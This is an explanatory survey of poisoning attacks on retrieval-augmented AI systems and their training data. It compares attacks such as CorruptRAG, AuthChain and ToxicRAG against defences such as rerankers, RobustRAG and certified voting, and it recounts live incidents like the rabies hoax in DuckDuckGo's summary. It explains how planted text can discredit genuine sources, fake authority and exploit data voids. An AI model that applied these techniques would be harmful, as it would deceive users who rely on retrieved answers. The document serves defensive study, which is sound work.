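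A planted page works better when it explains why the genuine pages disagree with it than when it only contradicts them. Suppose four genuine pages say the spring at Aldermoor is unsafe and a planted fifth says it is safe. If the fifth page only contradicts the others, it is outnumbered, and the model may also have learned the correct answer in training. But if it adds that the warnings date from before a repair, the other pages' agreement counts for little, because out-of-date pages would agree with each other too. The genuine pages don't rebut this explanation because their writers had never heard of the repair.

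A developer can't simply have the model ignore such pages, because honest corrections look the same. If the council really did repair the spring, its notice would also say that the old warnings no longer applied. Keeping up with changes like this is one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they gave the model additional correct information, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but the success rate of CorruptRAG, whose text had already discredited that information, fell only to about 80%.

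The appearance of authority has a similar effect. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack based on it. The planted document connects every element of the question in one self-contained account and adds an institution's endorsement and a recent date. Averaged over six models, the attack succeeded on 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS-MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions.

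Chang and colleagues also tested the endorsement and date without the rest of the attack. They chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without looking anything up, replaced the correct answers in genuine documents with false ones, and mixed these with unaltered documents. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer 2.5% of the time. Adding the endorsement and date to the false documents raised this to 46.1%. The experiment didn't test the two separately, so either could account for most of the increase.

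The attack succeeded less often when three rounds of relevant conversation came before the target question. The researchers tested this because people often ask a chatbot several related questions in a row. With GPT-3.5, AuthChain's success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suspect that the earlier conversation contained some support for the correct answer. Nearly all the other tests use isolated questions, so they may overstate the danger to someone in the middle of a long chat.

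*ToxicRAG* combines the two approaches. Its planted document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and cites several authorities for the new answer. The paper also compares five attacks on four small open models, using one planted document per question for each attack. The table shows the range of success rates across those models.

| Attack | What the planted text does | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
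|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | States the false answer | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | Calls the true answer outdated | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, prose | Does the same in ordinary prose | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | Adds authority and a full chain of evidence | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | Tells a story of change and cites several authorities | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

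The ranking of the attacks is more informative than the percentages. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so almost half the collection was planted, though many of the planted passages concerned other questions. On MS-MARCO, which had 9,139 genuine passages, ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival shrank to between zero and four points. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not have been tested on exactly the same questions.

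### The same poison in four kinds of system

All these experiments used similar, simple RAG systems. Korn tested whether a different design would help. The answering model was GPT-5-mini in every test, and the knowledge base was the same collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Korn chose 921 questions for which the retriever normally found a relevant passage with the correct answer, then added one planted document for each.

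- **Plain RAG** puts the ten best passages into a single request to the model.
- **Agentic RAG** lets the model decide what to search for, read individual documents and search again before it answers.
- **Debate** gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies answer, read each other's answers and revise their own, and then another copy writes the final response. Korn rebuilt this design from an existing system called MADAM-RAG.
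- **The recursive design** gathers every passage from every article that looks relevant, typically about 2,600 passages. The model writes code to search and compare them, and hands parts of the job to further copies of itself.

Each design was tested against two kinds of planted document with the same false answer. One was a naturally written passage that stated the answer, and the other was the prose version of CorruptRAG, which also discredits rival sources. To keep the comparison fair, the success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly before the attack and for which the planted text reached the model. The last column shows how often the design gave a wrong answer outright across all 921 questions.

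| Design | Correct with no attack | Success of plain contradiction | Success of CorruptRAG | Outright wrong answers under CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 73% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 29% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 2% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 29% |

Three of the designs are almost equally accurate when not under attack, but CorruptRAG succeeds more than three times as often against plain RAG as against the recursive design. A developer who tested them only on ordinary questions would not see this difference.

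Korn's results also show how much each of Zou and colleagues' two conditions contributes. In plain RAG, the retriever chose the simple false passage for about 61.5% of the questions, and the attack succeeded in 52.1% of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 32%. The retriever chose the CorruptRAG text almost every time, and the attack then succeeded 83.0% of the time. Korn attributes 32 percentage points of the difference to the more persuasive wording and 18 to better retrieval. For agentic RAG, wording accounts for 30 of the 34.5 points. This is a breakdown of observed results, so it doesn't prove that removing the persuasive wording would remove the same share of successes.

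Agentic RAG resists simple falsehoods well, probably because a second search can find enough accurate passages to outweigh the false one. It is much less resistant to a text written to make it distrust those passages. When it gave a wrong answer, it repeated some of the attack's language about outdated or incorrect sources 63% of the time, compared with 34% for plain RAG. A user would then see a false answer along with a plausible reason to dismiss the pages that contradict it.

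Even with no planted text, the debate design failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions, either because it listed several possibilities or because it reached no conclusion. Most of the ten passages probably didn't contain the answer, so the copies reading them could add little except disagreement. Korn's version also differed from the original system and performed much worse than the results reported for that system, so its results are weak evidence against debate in general.

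Korn's definition of success further complicates the comparison. Under CorruptRAG, Korn counts the attack on the debate design as successful on 478 of the 921 questions, but the design gave an outright wrong answer to only 14. Almost all of the 478 must be responses that mentioned the false answer without committing to it. This is much less harmful than a confident falsehood, since the user can see that something is unsettled. If only outright wrong answers are counted, the agentic and recursive designs are level, and debate is by far the safest, although it is also the least useful.

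The recursive design may do better because it reasons better about conflicting sources, or because the planted text has less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. Korn couldn't separate these explanations, because most of the larger collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once. The recursive design is also slow, typically taking 79.5 seconds to answer, compared with 11.0 for agentic RAG and 6.4 for plain RAG.

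GPT-5-mini also graded the answers. Korn labelled 384 of them by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 86.5%. The judge was much less reliable at identifying answers that were correct and also warned the user about a bad source. Only about 48.5% of the answers it put in this category belonged there. Under CorruptRAG, it put 7.5% of plain RAG's answers and 21.6% of the debate design's in this category, but Korn's corrected estimates are 3–4% and 10–11%. So even a system that resists the attack rarely warns the user that someone may have tampered with its sources.

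The study covers one model, GPT-5-mini, and one set of factual questions, many of which the model could probably answer from its training. Questions with very short answers were the easiest to attack in every design. GPT-5-mini is well behind the best current models, and Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted poisoning much better than others. The figures are therefore not reliable estimates for today's leading assistants.

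### What a reranker catches

Many commercial systems add a reranker between the retriever and the model. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) noted that earlier attack studies had mostly omitted this component. They trained two rerankers on ordinary documents, with no poisoned examples, then repeated the older attacks on 500 questions from Natural Questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to answer them.

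| Attack | Success without a reranker | With MiniLM reranker | With ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Plain false statement | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, prose | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |

Yang and colleagues think that reading the question and the passage together helps a reranker detect incoherent passages, such as a question with a claim attached. They also add the question to every candidate passage before reranking, which removes the advantage of a planted text that already contains the question.

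In the second row, a plain false statement, with no trick to improve its ranking, loses little of its success, while PoisonedRAG and the prose version of CorruptRAG drop to about the same level. The reranker seems to remove most of what these attacks gain from their construction, but little of the effect of the false statement itself. With the MiniLM reranker, the system still gave PoisonedRAG's answer more often than the correct one, 34.8% of the time against 28.6%. Without an attack, it answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly.

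The results also depend heavily on the set-up. CorruptRAG's template version succeeded 85.8% of the time here without a reranker, but 47% in *ToxicRAG*'s test with a Llama 3 model of the same size. The two studies used different retrievers, knowledge bases and ways of judging success, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

### Agents and their memory

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the attack also succeeded less often against an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. With five planted texts per question, it succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO, compared with more than 90% against the simple system. The agent writes its own search queries, so the attacker has less control over the queries that the planted text has to match.

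That agent searched a collection of documents and kept no long-term memory. An assistant's stored notes are also text that it looks up, so a planted note would have to meet the same two conditions. It might meet them more easily, because one user's notes contain far less competing text than Wikipedia does. Yang and colleagues mention AgentPoison, a backdoor-like attack on agents in which the planted text takes effect only when the user's request contains a trigger.

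### Defences and where they act

An operator's first chance to intervene is before a document enters the index. One defense is to reject text with high perplexity, on the theory that machine-made attacks read unnaturally. Zou and colleagues found that this didn't work, because GPT-4 had written their planted texts, which were as fluent as the genuine passages. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the planted texts would also have rejected a large share of the clean ones. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because the language model had worded each text differently.

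Another option is to have a language model inspect the documents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried a detector of this kind, which caught 95% of texts with hidden instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts. It also wrongly flagged 20% of clean material. A false statement doesn't look out of place in an encyclopedia the way an instruction addressed to the model does.

Operators can also reword the user's question before searching, in the hope that a text written to match the original wording will no longer rank highly. This reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%, and that of CorruptRAG's template version from 97% to 91%. The effect is small because a reworded question still has much the same embedding as the original.

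Another defense is to give the model more passages to read after retrieval. With 50 passages instead of five, at most five of them planted, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, less than half its original rate. However, the longer input makes each answer more expensive. A reranker can also be applied at this stage. In Yang and colleagues' figures, it is one of the more effective defenses, and it also improves ordinary answers.

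The last opportunity comes while the model is writing. Chang and colleagues tested AuthChain against two systems that change this step. InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved documents support an answer before it settles on one. AstuteRAG has the model compare the documents with what it learned in training and sort out the conflicts. Averaged over the six models, the success rates were:

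| Dataset | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 87% | 46% | 41% |
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 39% | 29% |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 41% | 29% |

Chang and colleagues present these results as a success for the attack, because AuthChain did better than earlier attacks under both defences. Defenders could equally find them encouraging, because both defences cut the attack's success by roughly half or more. The protection is still incomplete, since average accuracy with AstuteRAG on Natural Questions fell from about 81% without an attack to 63% with one.

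AstuteRAG also relies on the model already knowing something about the subject. That suits benchmarks built from Wikipedia, which most models have seen in training. AstuteRAG would help less with a company's private files or the water at Aldermoor, where the model has little to compare the documents with. Telling the model to disregard instructions in the retrieved text is simpler but doesn't address the problem. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test, it reduced the success rate of hidden instructions from 78% to 63% and left that of CorruptRAG's template version at 94%.

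### What happens when attackers adapt

A defence usually looks best against attacks whose designers didn't plan for it. Additional correct information works well against PoisonedRAG, but CorruptRAG's design makes this defence less effective. A reranker almost eliminates the template version of CorruptRAG, so Yang and colleagues designed an attack with rerankers in mind.

Yang and colleagues' attack starts with fluent text in a style that rerankers tend to favour, then changes individual characters, affecting about 1% of the text, to raise the reranker's score. They report that it is effective against systems with rerankers, even with only one planted document. The character changes require access to the reranker's weights, which is plausible because many companies use rerankers that anyone can download. An attacker without that access can use the fluent text alone.

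Korn's comparison has the same limitation, because it used identical planted documents against every design. Korn expects that an attacker who knew the design could do better, for example by writing arguments meant to win a debate or text meant to interfere with the recursive system's code. The 24.4% success rate against the recursive design is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measure of its safety. *ToxicRAG* doesn't settle the matter either, because its experiments included no defences.

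Certified defences try to escape this cycle by proving a limit on what any attacker can achieve with a given number of planted passages. Other tools look for the responsible passage after a bad answer appears. Chang and colleagues also suggest measures that don't depend on recognising a particular style of attack, such as checking new claims against trusted sources before indexing them and watching for clusters of submissions that support the same story. For a company wiki, restricting who can add documents may be simpler.

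## What can be proved about poisoning and resistance to it

A proof covers every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has tried yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Theorists have studied how fast a model's overall quality falls as the poisoned share of its training data grows, and what a system can guarantee when an attacker controls a limited number of documents.

### Why damage should grow with the square of the poison

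Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, start with a model whose weights are the best possible for clean data. Let ε be the poisoned share of the training data, and let the loss be the model's average error with weights θ. Training on the mixture minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

The effect of a small ε follows in three steps.

1. At the clean optimum θ₀ the slope of the clean loss is zero, so only the poison pulls on the weights. Its pull is ε × g, where g is the slope of the poison loss at θ₀.
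2. The clean loss curves upwards around θ₀ and pulls back harder the further the weights move. If H is that curvature, the two pulls balance when θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹g. Twice the poison moves the weights twice as far.
3. Near the bottom of a bowl, height rises with the square of the distance from the lowest point. The extra loss on clean text is therefore about ½ε² × gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g, where G is the curvature of the loss used for evaluation.

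For example, a model with a single weight w might have a clean loss of w² and a poison loss of (w − 1)². If a fraction ε of the training data is poisoned, the combined loss is lowest at exactly w = ε, where the clean loss is ε². With 1% poison, the weight moves by 0.01 and the clean loss rises by 0.0001. With 2% poison, the weight moves twice as far and the clean loss rises four times as much.

Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any sufficiently smooth objective with a proper minimum. Because the objective is smooth (strictly, analytic), only whole-number powers of ε can appear. The slope is zero at the minimum, which rules out the first power, so the lowest remaining power is generally ε².

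### Why measured models depart from the square

The same team trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison, which was either random characters or unexpected French. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an otherwise identical unpoisoned model. The increase in perplexity did follow a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number. It started near 1, then fell during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

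With a power below 2, small doses of poison do more harm than a square law would predict. Suppose 1% poison raises perplexity by 10%. A tenth as much poison would raise it by 0.1% under a square law, but by about 0.3% with a power of 1.5.

Since smooth objectives can't produce such a power, something in the training must break the smoothness. Halder and colleagues propose heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Imagine a learner that limits the influence of extreme examples by cutting them off at some level τ. A high cut-off preserves more of the rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence. If the error from lost clean data shrinks as τ^(−β) and the error from poison grows as ε × τ^γ, the two are equal when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Loss goes with the square of the error, so

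extra loss ∝ ε^(2β/(β+γ))

With β = 3 and γ = 1, the power is 1.5. With lighter tails β is larger, and the power approaches 2 again.

Language models have no explicit cut-off, but stopping training after a finite time may act as one. Training learns quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat. Longer training recovers more of the clean signal in the flat directions, but a little poison can also push the weights a long way in those directions. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters gave some support for the heavy tail this account requires. Several other assumptions remain untested, and the team presents the mechanism as plausible rather than established.

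Extrapolating from the fitted curves is risky. In the simplified model that the team solved exactly, the power depends on how much data there is for each parameter. When data is plentiful, clean examples dilute the poison everywhere. When data is scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate a feature that few clean examples cover. For one setting of the tail, the power is 1.5 with plentiful data and about 0.67 with scarce data. The experiments also used larger shares of poison than most studies of targeted attacks, so the curves provide little evidence about the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

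These results concern average quality on clean text, which is a poor guide to targeted falsehoods. The slope need not be zero for the probability of a particular answer, such as whether Aldermoor's spring is safe, and the same algebra suggests that this probability can change in proportion to ε rather than ε². In the one-weight example, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001. This may partly explain why Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models repeated more errors without scoring worse on benchmarks. The square law is also consistent with the finding that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, since clean test text never contains the trigger.

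### Splitting the training data and taking a vote

Guarantees against targeted attacks come from limiting the influence of any one document. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for training data. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k piles based only on the example's content. The developer trains one model on each pile, and the k models vote on every answer. Adding or removing one example changes only one pile, and so at most one vote.

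If the winning answer leads the runner-up by more than 2r votes, an attacker who adds or removes up to r examples cannot change the result. Each spoiled model takes one vote from the winner and can give it to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by at most two. This kind of proof for a particular answer is called a certificate. It holds whatever the attacker writes, even with full knowledge of the defence. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does nothing without poisoned training data.

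The price is accuracy, because each model learns from a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on image recognition.

| Image set | Models voting | Accuracy without attack | Additions or removals that at least half the test images provably withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
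| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, as accuracy is below half |

A model can learn digits from 20 or 50 examples, but not the harder images, and past a certain point adding voters weakened the guarantees. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger certificates from notably fewer models by examining how robust each one is, instead of assuming that one bad example can corrupt it completely. This result covers only attacks that change training labels.

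Text is harder to certify because each word affects the ones after it and many different sentences are equally acceptable. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore separate stability, meaning that poisoning changes no word of the output, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't make the model produce any output on a list of harmful ones. If poisoning changed "The water is unsafe" to "Don't drink the water", stability would fail, but the change would be harmless. Validity is closer to what someone deciding whether to drink the water needs, although someone has to specify the harmful outputs in advance.

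Ghitu and Wicker's method certified that an agent's tool calls would stay valid against attackers who alter up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, it certified stability over stretches of eight tokens. In tests with actual backdoors, its voting design also cut attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. The certificates cover the training that follows pretraining. The method has to run many models for each answer, and Ghitu and Wicker describe the resulting delay as an open problem.

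Applying this to pretraining looks impractical for now. A guarantee against 250 planted documents needs a lead of at least 501 votes, so a developer would have to train at least 501 separate language models, even if all the models always agreed.

### Reading each passage alone

Voting takes much less computation at the retrieval stage because it requires no extra training. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a system in which the model reads each retrieved passage separately and either answers from that passage alone or says "I don't know". The system then combines the answers.

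Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the Aldermoor spring. Seven lead the model to the true answer, "unsafe", one leads it to "safe", and two lead it to neither. In the worst case, the attacker replaces passages that lead to "unsafe".

| True passages replaced | Votes for "unsafe" | Votes for "safe" | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

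Each replacement cuts the lead by two, so the true answer still wins after two replacements but ties after three. The wording of the planted passages does not affect this count.

An attacker who can only add pages may do less damage. New pages push out the lowest-ranked pages in the top ten, which the attacker doesn't choose. If the two silent passages rank last, three new pages displace both of them and one true passage, and "unsafe" still leads by six votes to four. A fourth new page ties the vote at five each.

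Isolation also counters CorruptRAG's trick of calling rival pages outdated. The copy of the model that reads the planted page doesn't receive the other pages, and the copies that read those pages don't receive the dismissal. But isolation also weakens honest corrections. If the council repaired the spring last week, its notice would get one vote against nine from outdated warnings.

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, because it would count "unsafe" and "not fit to drink" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues offer two methods for free text. One extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final response from the common ones. The other adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each passage separately. A passage can add at most 1 to any word's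 total, which limits its influence. If no word has a clear lead, the system can use the word the model would choose without any passages.

To certify the keyword method, the researchers work out which keywords an attacker could push above or below the threshold, generate a response for every possible combination of them, and record the worst one. The certified accuracy is the share of questions for which even the worst response is correct.

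The evaluation used 100 questions per dataset, with ten passages from Google Search and one under the attacker's control. Without an attack, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered 81% of multiple-choice news questions correctly. Its certified accuracy was 71%, meaning that for 71% of the questions, nothing an attacker could put in one passage would make the answer wrong. When the model wrote short answers to news questions using the keyword method, its accuracy was 71% without an attack and its certified accuracy was 38%.

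Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the system answered 72% of the questions correctly, including some of the 62% that the proof does not cover. The attack succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 80% against the undefended system. The true worst-case accuracy is between the 38% that the proof guarantees and the 72% measured under this attack.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Its model also reads passages one at a time, so it can't combine facts from several of them. When there was no attack, later tests by the RAGSentinel team found that RobustRAG lowered Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA's multi-article questions from 73% to 57%.

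### Looking for a consensus in the embeddings

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid that drawback by removing suspicious documents before the model reads the rest together. For the filtering, a separate encoder embeds the question alone, then the question with each document. The difference between the two embeddings represents what that document contributes. The system limits extreme values and then subtracts the average contribution, which removes the subject that all the documents share. What remains should reflect their differences, including any disagreement over the answer.

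The system then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents. A few extreme points can shift this median much less than they can shift an average. The system gives poor scores to documents that are far from the median or have no close neighbours, and it passes at most half of the documents to the model.

Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every poisoned document under three main conditions. Poisoned documents must make up less than half of those retrieved, the honest ones must lie close together, and every poisoned one must lie far enough from every honest one. The last condition makes the guarantee weaker than RobustRAG's, because it restricts how the encoder can represent the attacker's text. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents won't meet it. An operator can't check it on a live question, because that would require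 knowing which documents were poisoned.

The evidence that the conditions often hold comes from experiments. With one poisoned document among ten, three kinds of attack succeeded 3% to 11% of the time across three datasets and three models. For Mistral on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 40% to 4%. The system took about one second per question, compared with half a second for ordinary RAG and three seconds for RobustRAG. Accuracy without an attack sometimes stayed the same and sometimes fell sharply. For Llama 3.1 on MS-MARCO, it fell from 86% to 72%.

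The defence also failed before half the documents were poisoned. With four in ten poisoned, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly. The theorem helps to explain this, because it limits the median's drift from the honest documents only to k/(k − 2k′) times their spread, where k is the number of documents retrieved and k′ the number poisoned. For ten documents, the multiplier rises from 1.25 with one poisoned to 5 with four. The honest documents would then have to agree far more closely for the proof to apply, and real pages on one subject seldom agree that closely.

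Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, apply a similar idea to combinations of passages. Their system looks for the smallest region of the embedding space that contains more than half of all possible combinations of a given size. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, it reduced attack success on MS-MARCO to 1%, with 71% accuracy. The proof requires most combinations to contain no poison, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are clean, which is less than half. The certificate limits how far the combined embedding can move, but this doesn't by itself show that the final answer is true.

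### The assumptions behind the guarantees

All these certificates assume a limit on the number of poisoned items, which can't be established by mathematics alone. Xiang and colleagues argue that this number will usually be small in web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That is reasonable for a popular subject on a well-defended search engine, but less so for a company wiki that an insider can edit freely. Their published certified accuracies also come from test questions with known answers and clean passages, so they measure a system's general resistance, not whether a particular answer is safe.

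The count is also of passages, and one author can write many. If the bottling firm runs four websites, it gets four votes. It would also get four votes if four honest travel writers copied its fake laboratory report, so separate authorship doesn't guarantee independence. In Levine and Feizi's scheme, exact copies of a training document go into the same pile, but changing a word can send a copy to another pile and spoil another model.

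The honest majority has to consist of passages that answer the question. Xiang and colleagues make this explicit by separating useful honest passages from merely harmless ones. The distinction matters because Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that retrieved passages often don't support the correct answer even without an attack. If two of ten passages say the spring is unsafe and the other eight don't mention it, replacing one of the two with a passage that says it is safe produces a tie.

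A data void is a topic on which little reliable text exists, so there is no honest majority. Suppose the council's page is the only genuine one about the spring's safety, and the bottling firm publishes three pages claiming the water is safe. The false answer wins a majority vote by three to one. A geometric filter may do worse and discard the council's page as the outlier. Neither outcome contradicts the theorems, because they assume conditions that a data void doesn't meet. Xiang and colleagues observe that a person with only such passages couldn't answer reliably either.

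Voting then favors the false claim, since the council would have to publish two more pages to tie the vote. Retrieving more documents won't help if the extra ones don't discuss the spring's safety. The system could refuse to answer without, for example, five supporting passages, but the firm could publish five. Search rank and publication dates can't show which page to trust, because an attacker can manipulate both. The system needs a reason other than the number of passages to trust the council's page more than the firm's.

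## Falsehoods planted on the live web, and reported incidents

Laboratory studies and proofs mostly start with the false text already in place. On the live web, an attacker has to get it published and found, and search engines, moderators and accurate pages can all interfere. Reported cases differ in how far the attacker got. Some are only plans. In others, someone published the text, but nobody has shown that it changed an answer. In some, an AI product repeated the falsehood, and in a few, a person lost money. News reports often fail to distinguish between these outcomes.

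### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Germain recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously. Chatbots also repeated a second ranking he invented, of traffic police who hula-hoop.

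Germain aimed at questions that make a chatbot search the web. The quick result is consistent with this, since developers don't retrain their models overnight. He also chose a subject with no competing pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures for searches on the topic are a flat line. The subject was a pure data void, and Germain says the trick is harder on some subjects.

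A week later, Grok, xAI's chatbot, still named Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion but described the article as a deliberate fake, according to an anonymous comment under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). By then, news coverage of the stunt had filled the void by giving search tools something accurate to find. A firm that quietly published a fake laboratory report about the spring at Aldermoor would get no such coverage.

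Google told Germain that the ranking systems behind its AI answers keep results "99% spam-free" and that it was working to address attempts to game them. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt and expose covert efforts to influence its tools. Google's figure may well be true of search as a whole, but it isn't very reassuring when only one page answers a question.

### Short comments on popular pages

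On a popular subject, a new page would have to compete with thousands of others. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech examined how an attacker could avoid this competition by adding a comment to a page that search engines already favour. They studied deep-research agents, which turn one question into many web searches and write a report with citations. An attacker can't predict the searches, so their variety might seem to protect the user.

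The team put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. In at least ten of the topics, each system retrieved some user-written page for more than one question. Most of these pages were on Reddit, where anyone can join a discussion, but one YouTube video came up for 11 questions comparing products.

The researchers used software to intercept the search results on their way to the agent and add about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the preview of one user-written page. They posted nothing on the live web. The agent received the added text only if the search returned that page, so the experiment measured the chance of retrieval. Most laboratory tests make retrieval easy for the attacker.

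| Share of reports | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report named the invented entity, given that the page came up | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| The report named the invented entity, out of all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The same, with a longer text at the end of three full Reddit threads | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

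The third row is the product of the first two. According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the planted text in 38–51% of reports, but the detailed results give that range for the measure in the second row. The invented entity appeared in 22–37% of all reports.

The last row is perhaps the fairest guide, because the first three assume the search engine would choose the planted comment for its preview of the page, which an attacker can't count on. In the last test, the agent received whole threads with about 130 planted words at the bottom, and the planted text made up less than 4% of everything it retrieved.

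The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. When searches returned the page, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the models are more likely to discount claims about an unknown currency. For weight-loss supplements, hardly any user-written page appeared in the search results more than once, probably because official health sites dominate them, so the attack had no suitable page to target.

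Triedman told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be particularly convincing to a model if it closely resembles the query. Retrievers also score text higher when it resembles the query, so someone who knows roughly what people ask can write text that is more likely both to be retrieved and to convince the model.

All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model much less capable than today's. The researchers didn't attack ChatGPT or Gemini, because that would have meant putting falsehoods where real people could find them. They could only count the citations in those products, which suggest that Google's research agent relies on user-written pages much more than OpenAI's does. They also didn't test how long a planted comment would survive Reddit's moderators.

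Blocking user-written sites altogether stops the attack. The researchers say this makes reports worse, but the scores they measured fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that their automated scoring misses much of what first-hand accounts contribute. Filtering out text that reads unnaturally would tend to remove genuine comments, because the planted ones were more fluent.

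### How a rabies hoax reached a search summary

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, Search Assist, said that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 and that Vice President JD Vance had also died of it. It also mentioned the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., in the story. Futurism first reported the incident. The AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page summarises the case and connects it to r/poisonai, a Reddit group.

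The group started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers, according to *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide). Its members post absurd falsehoods as fact, such as a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally bean soup. They hope that AI companies will collect the posts and embarrass themselves.

Only part of the path from these posts to the answer is clear. Search Assist cited a false article on a site called wkna49.com and an unrelated ABC News report, but nothing on Reddit. The database describes the false material as "associated with" the group, which leaves open who wrote the article and whether the Reddit posts helped Search Assist find it. The last step is better documented because anyone could see the citations. A reader who glanced at them would have seen a well-known news organisation apparently confirming the president's death.

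A made-up event can create a data void even about Trump, one of the most written-about people alive, because at first only the hoaxers have written about it. The search in the published screenshot, "when did trump die of rabies", was worded as if he had died, so it matched the hoax better than any genuine news. Search Assist also had little room for sources that contradicted the hoax, since DuckDuckGo's help pages say that each answer links to one or two sources.

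DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and promised further updates. The episode is weak evidence that people can damage the models themselves, although Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, presents it as a success for those who want to. Search Assist writes from pages it has just looked up, so it could give the false answer without any change to a model's weights. There is also no sign that the answer harmed anyone, and many of the people who saw it were presumably looking for the hoax.

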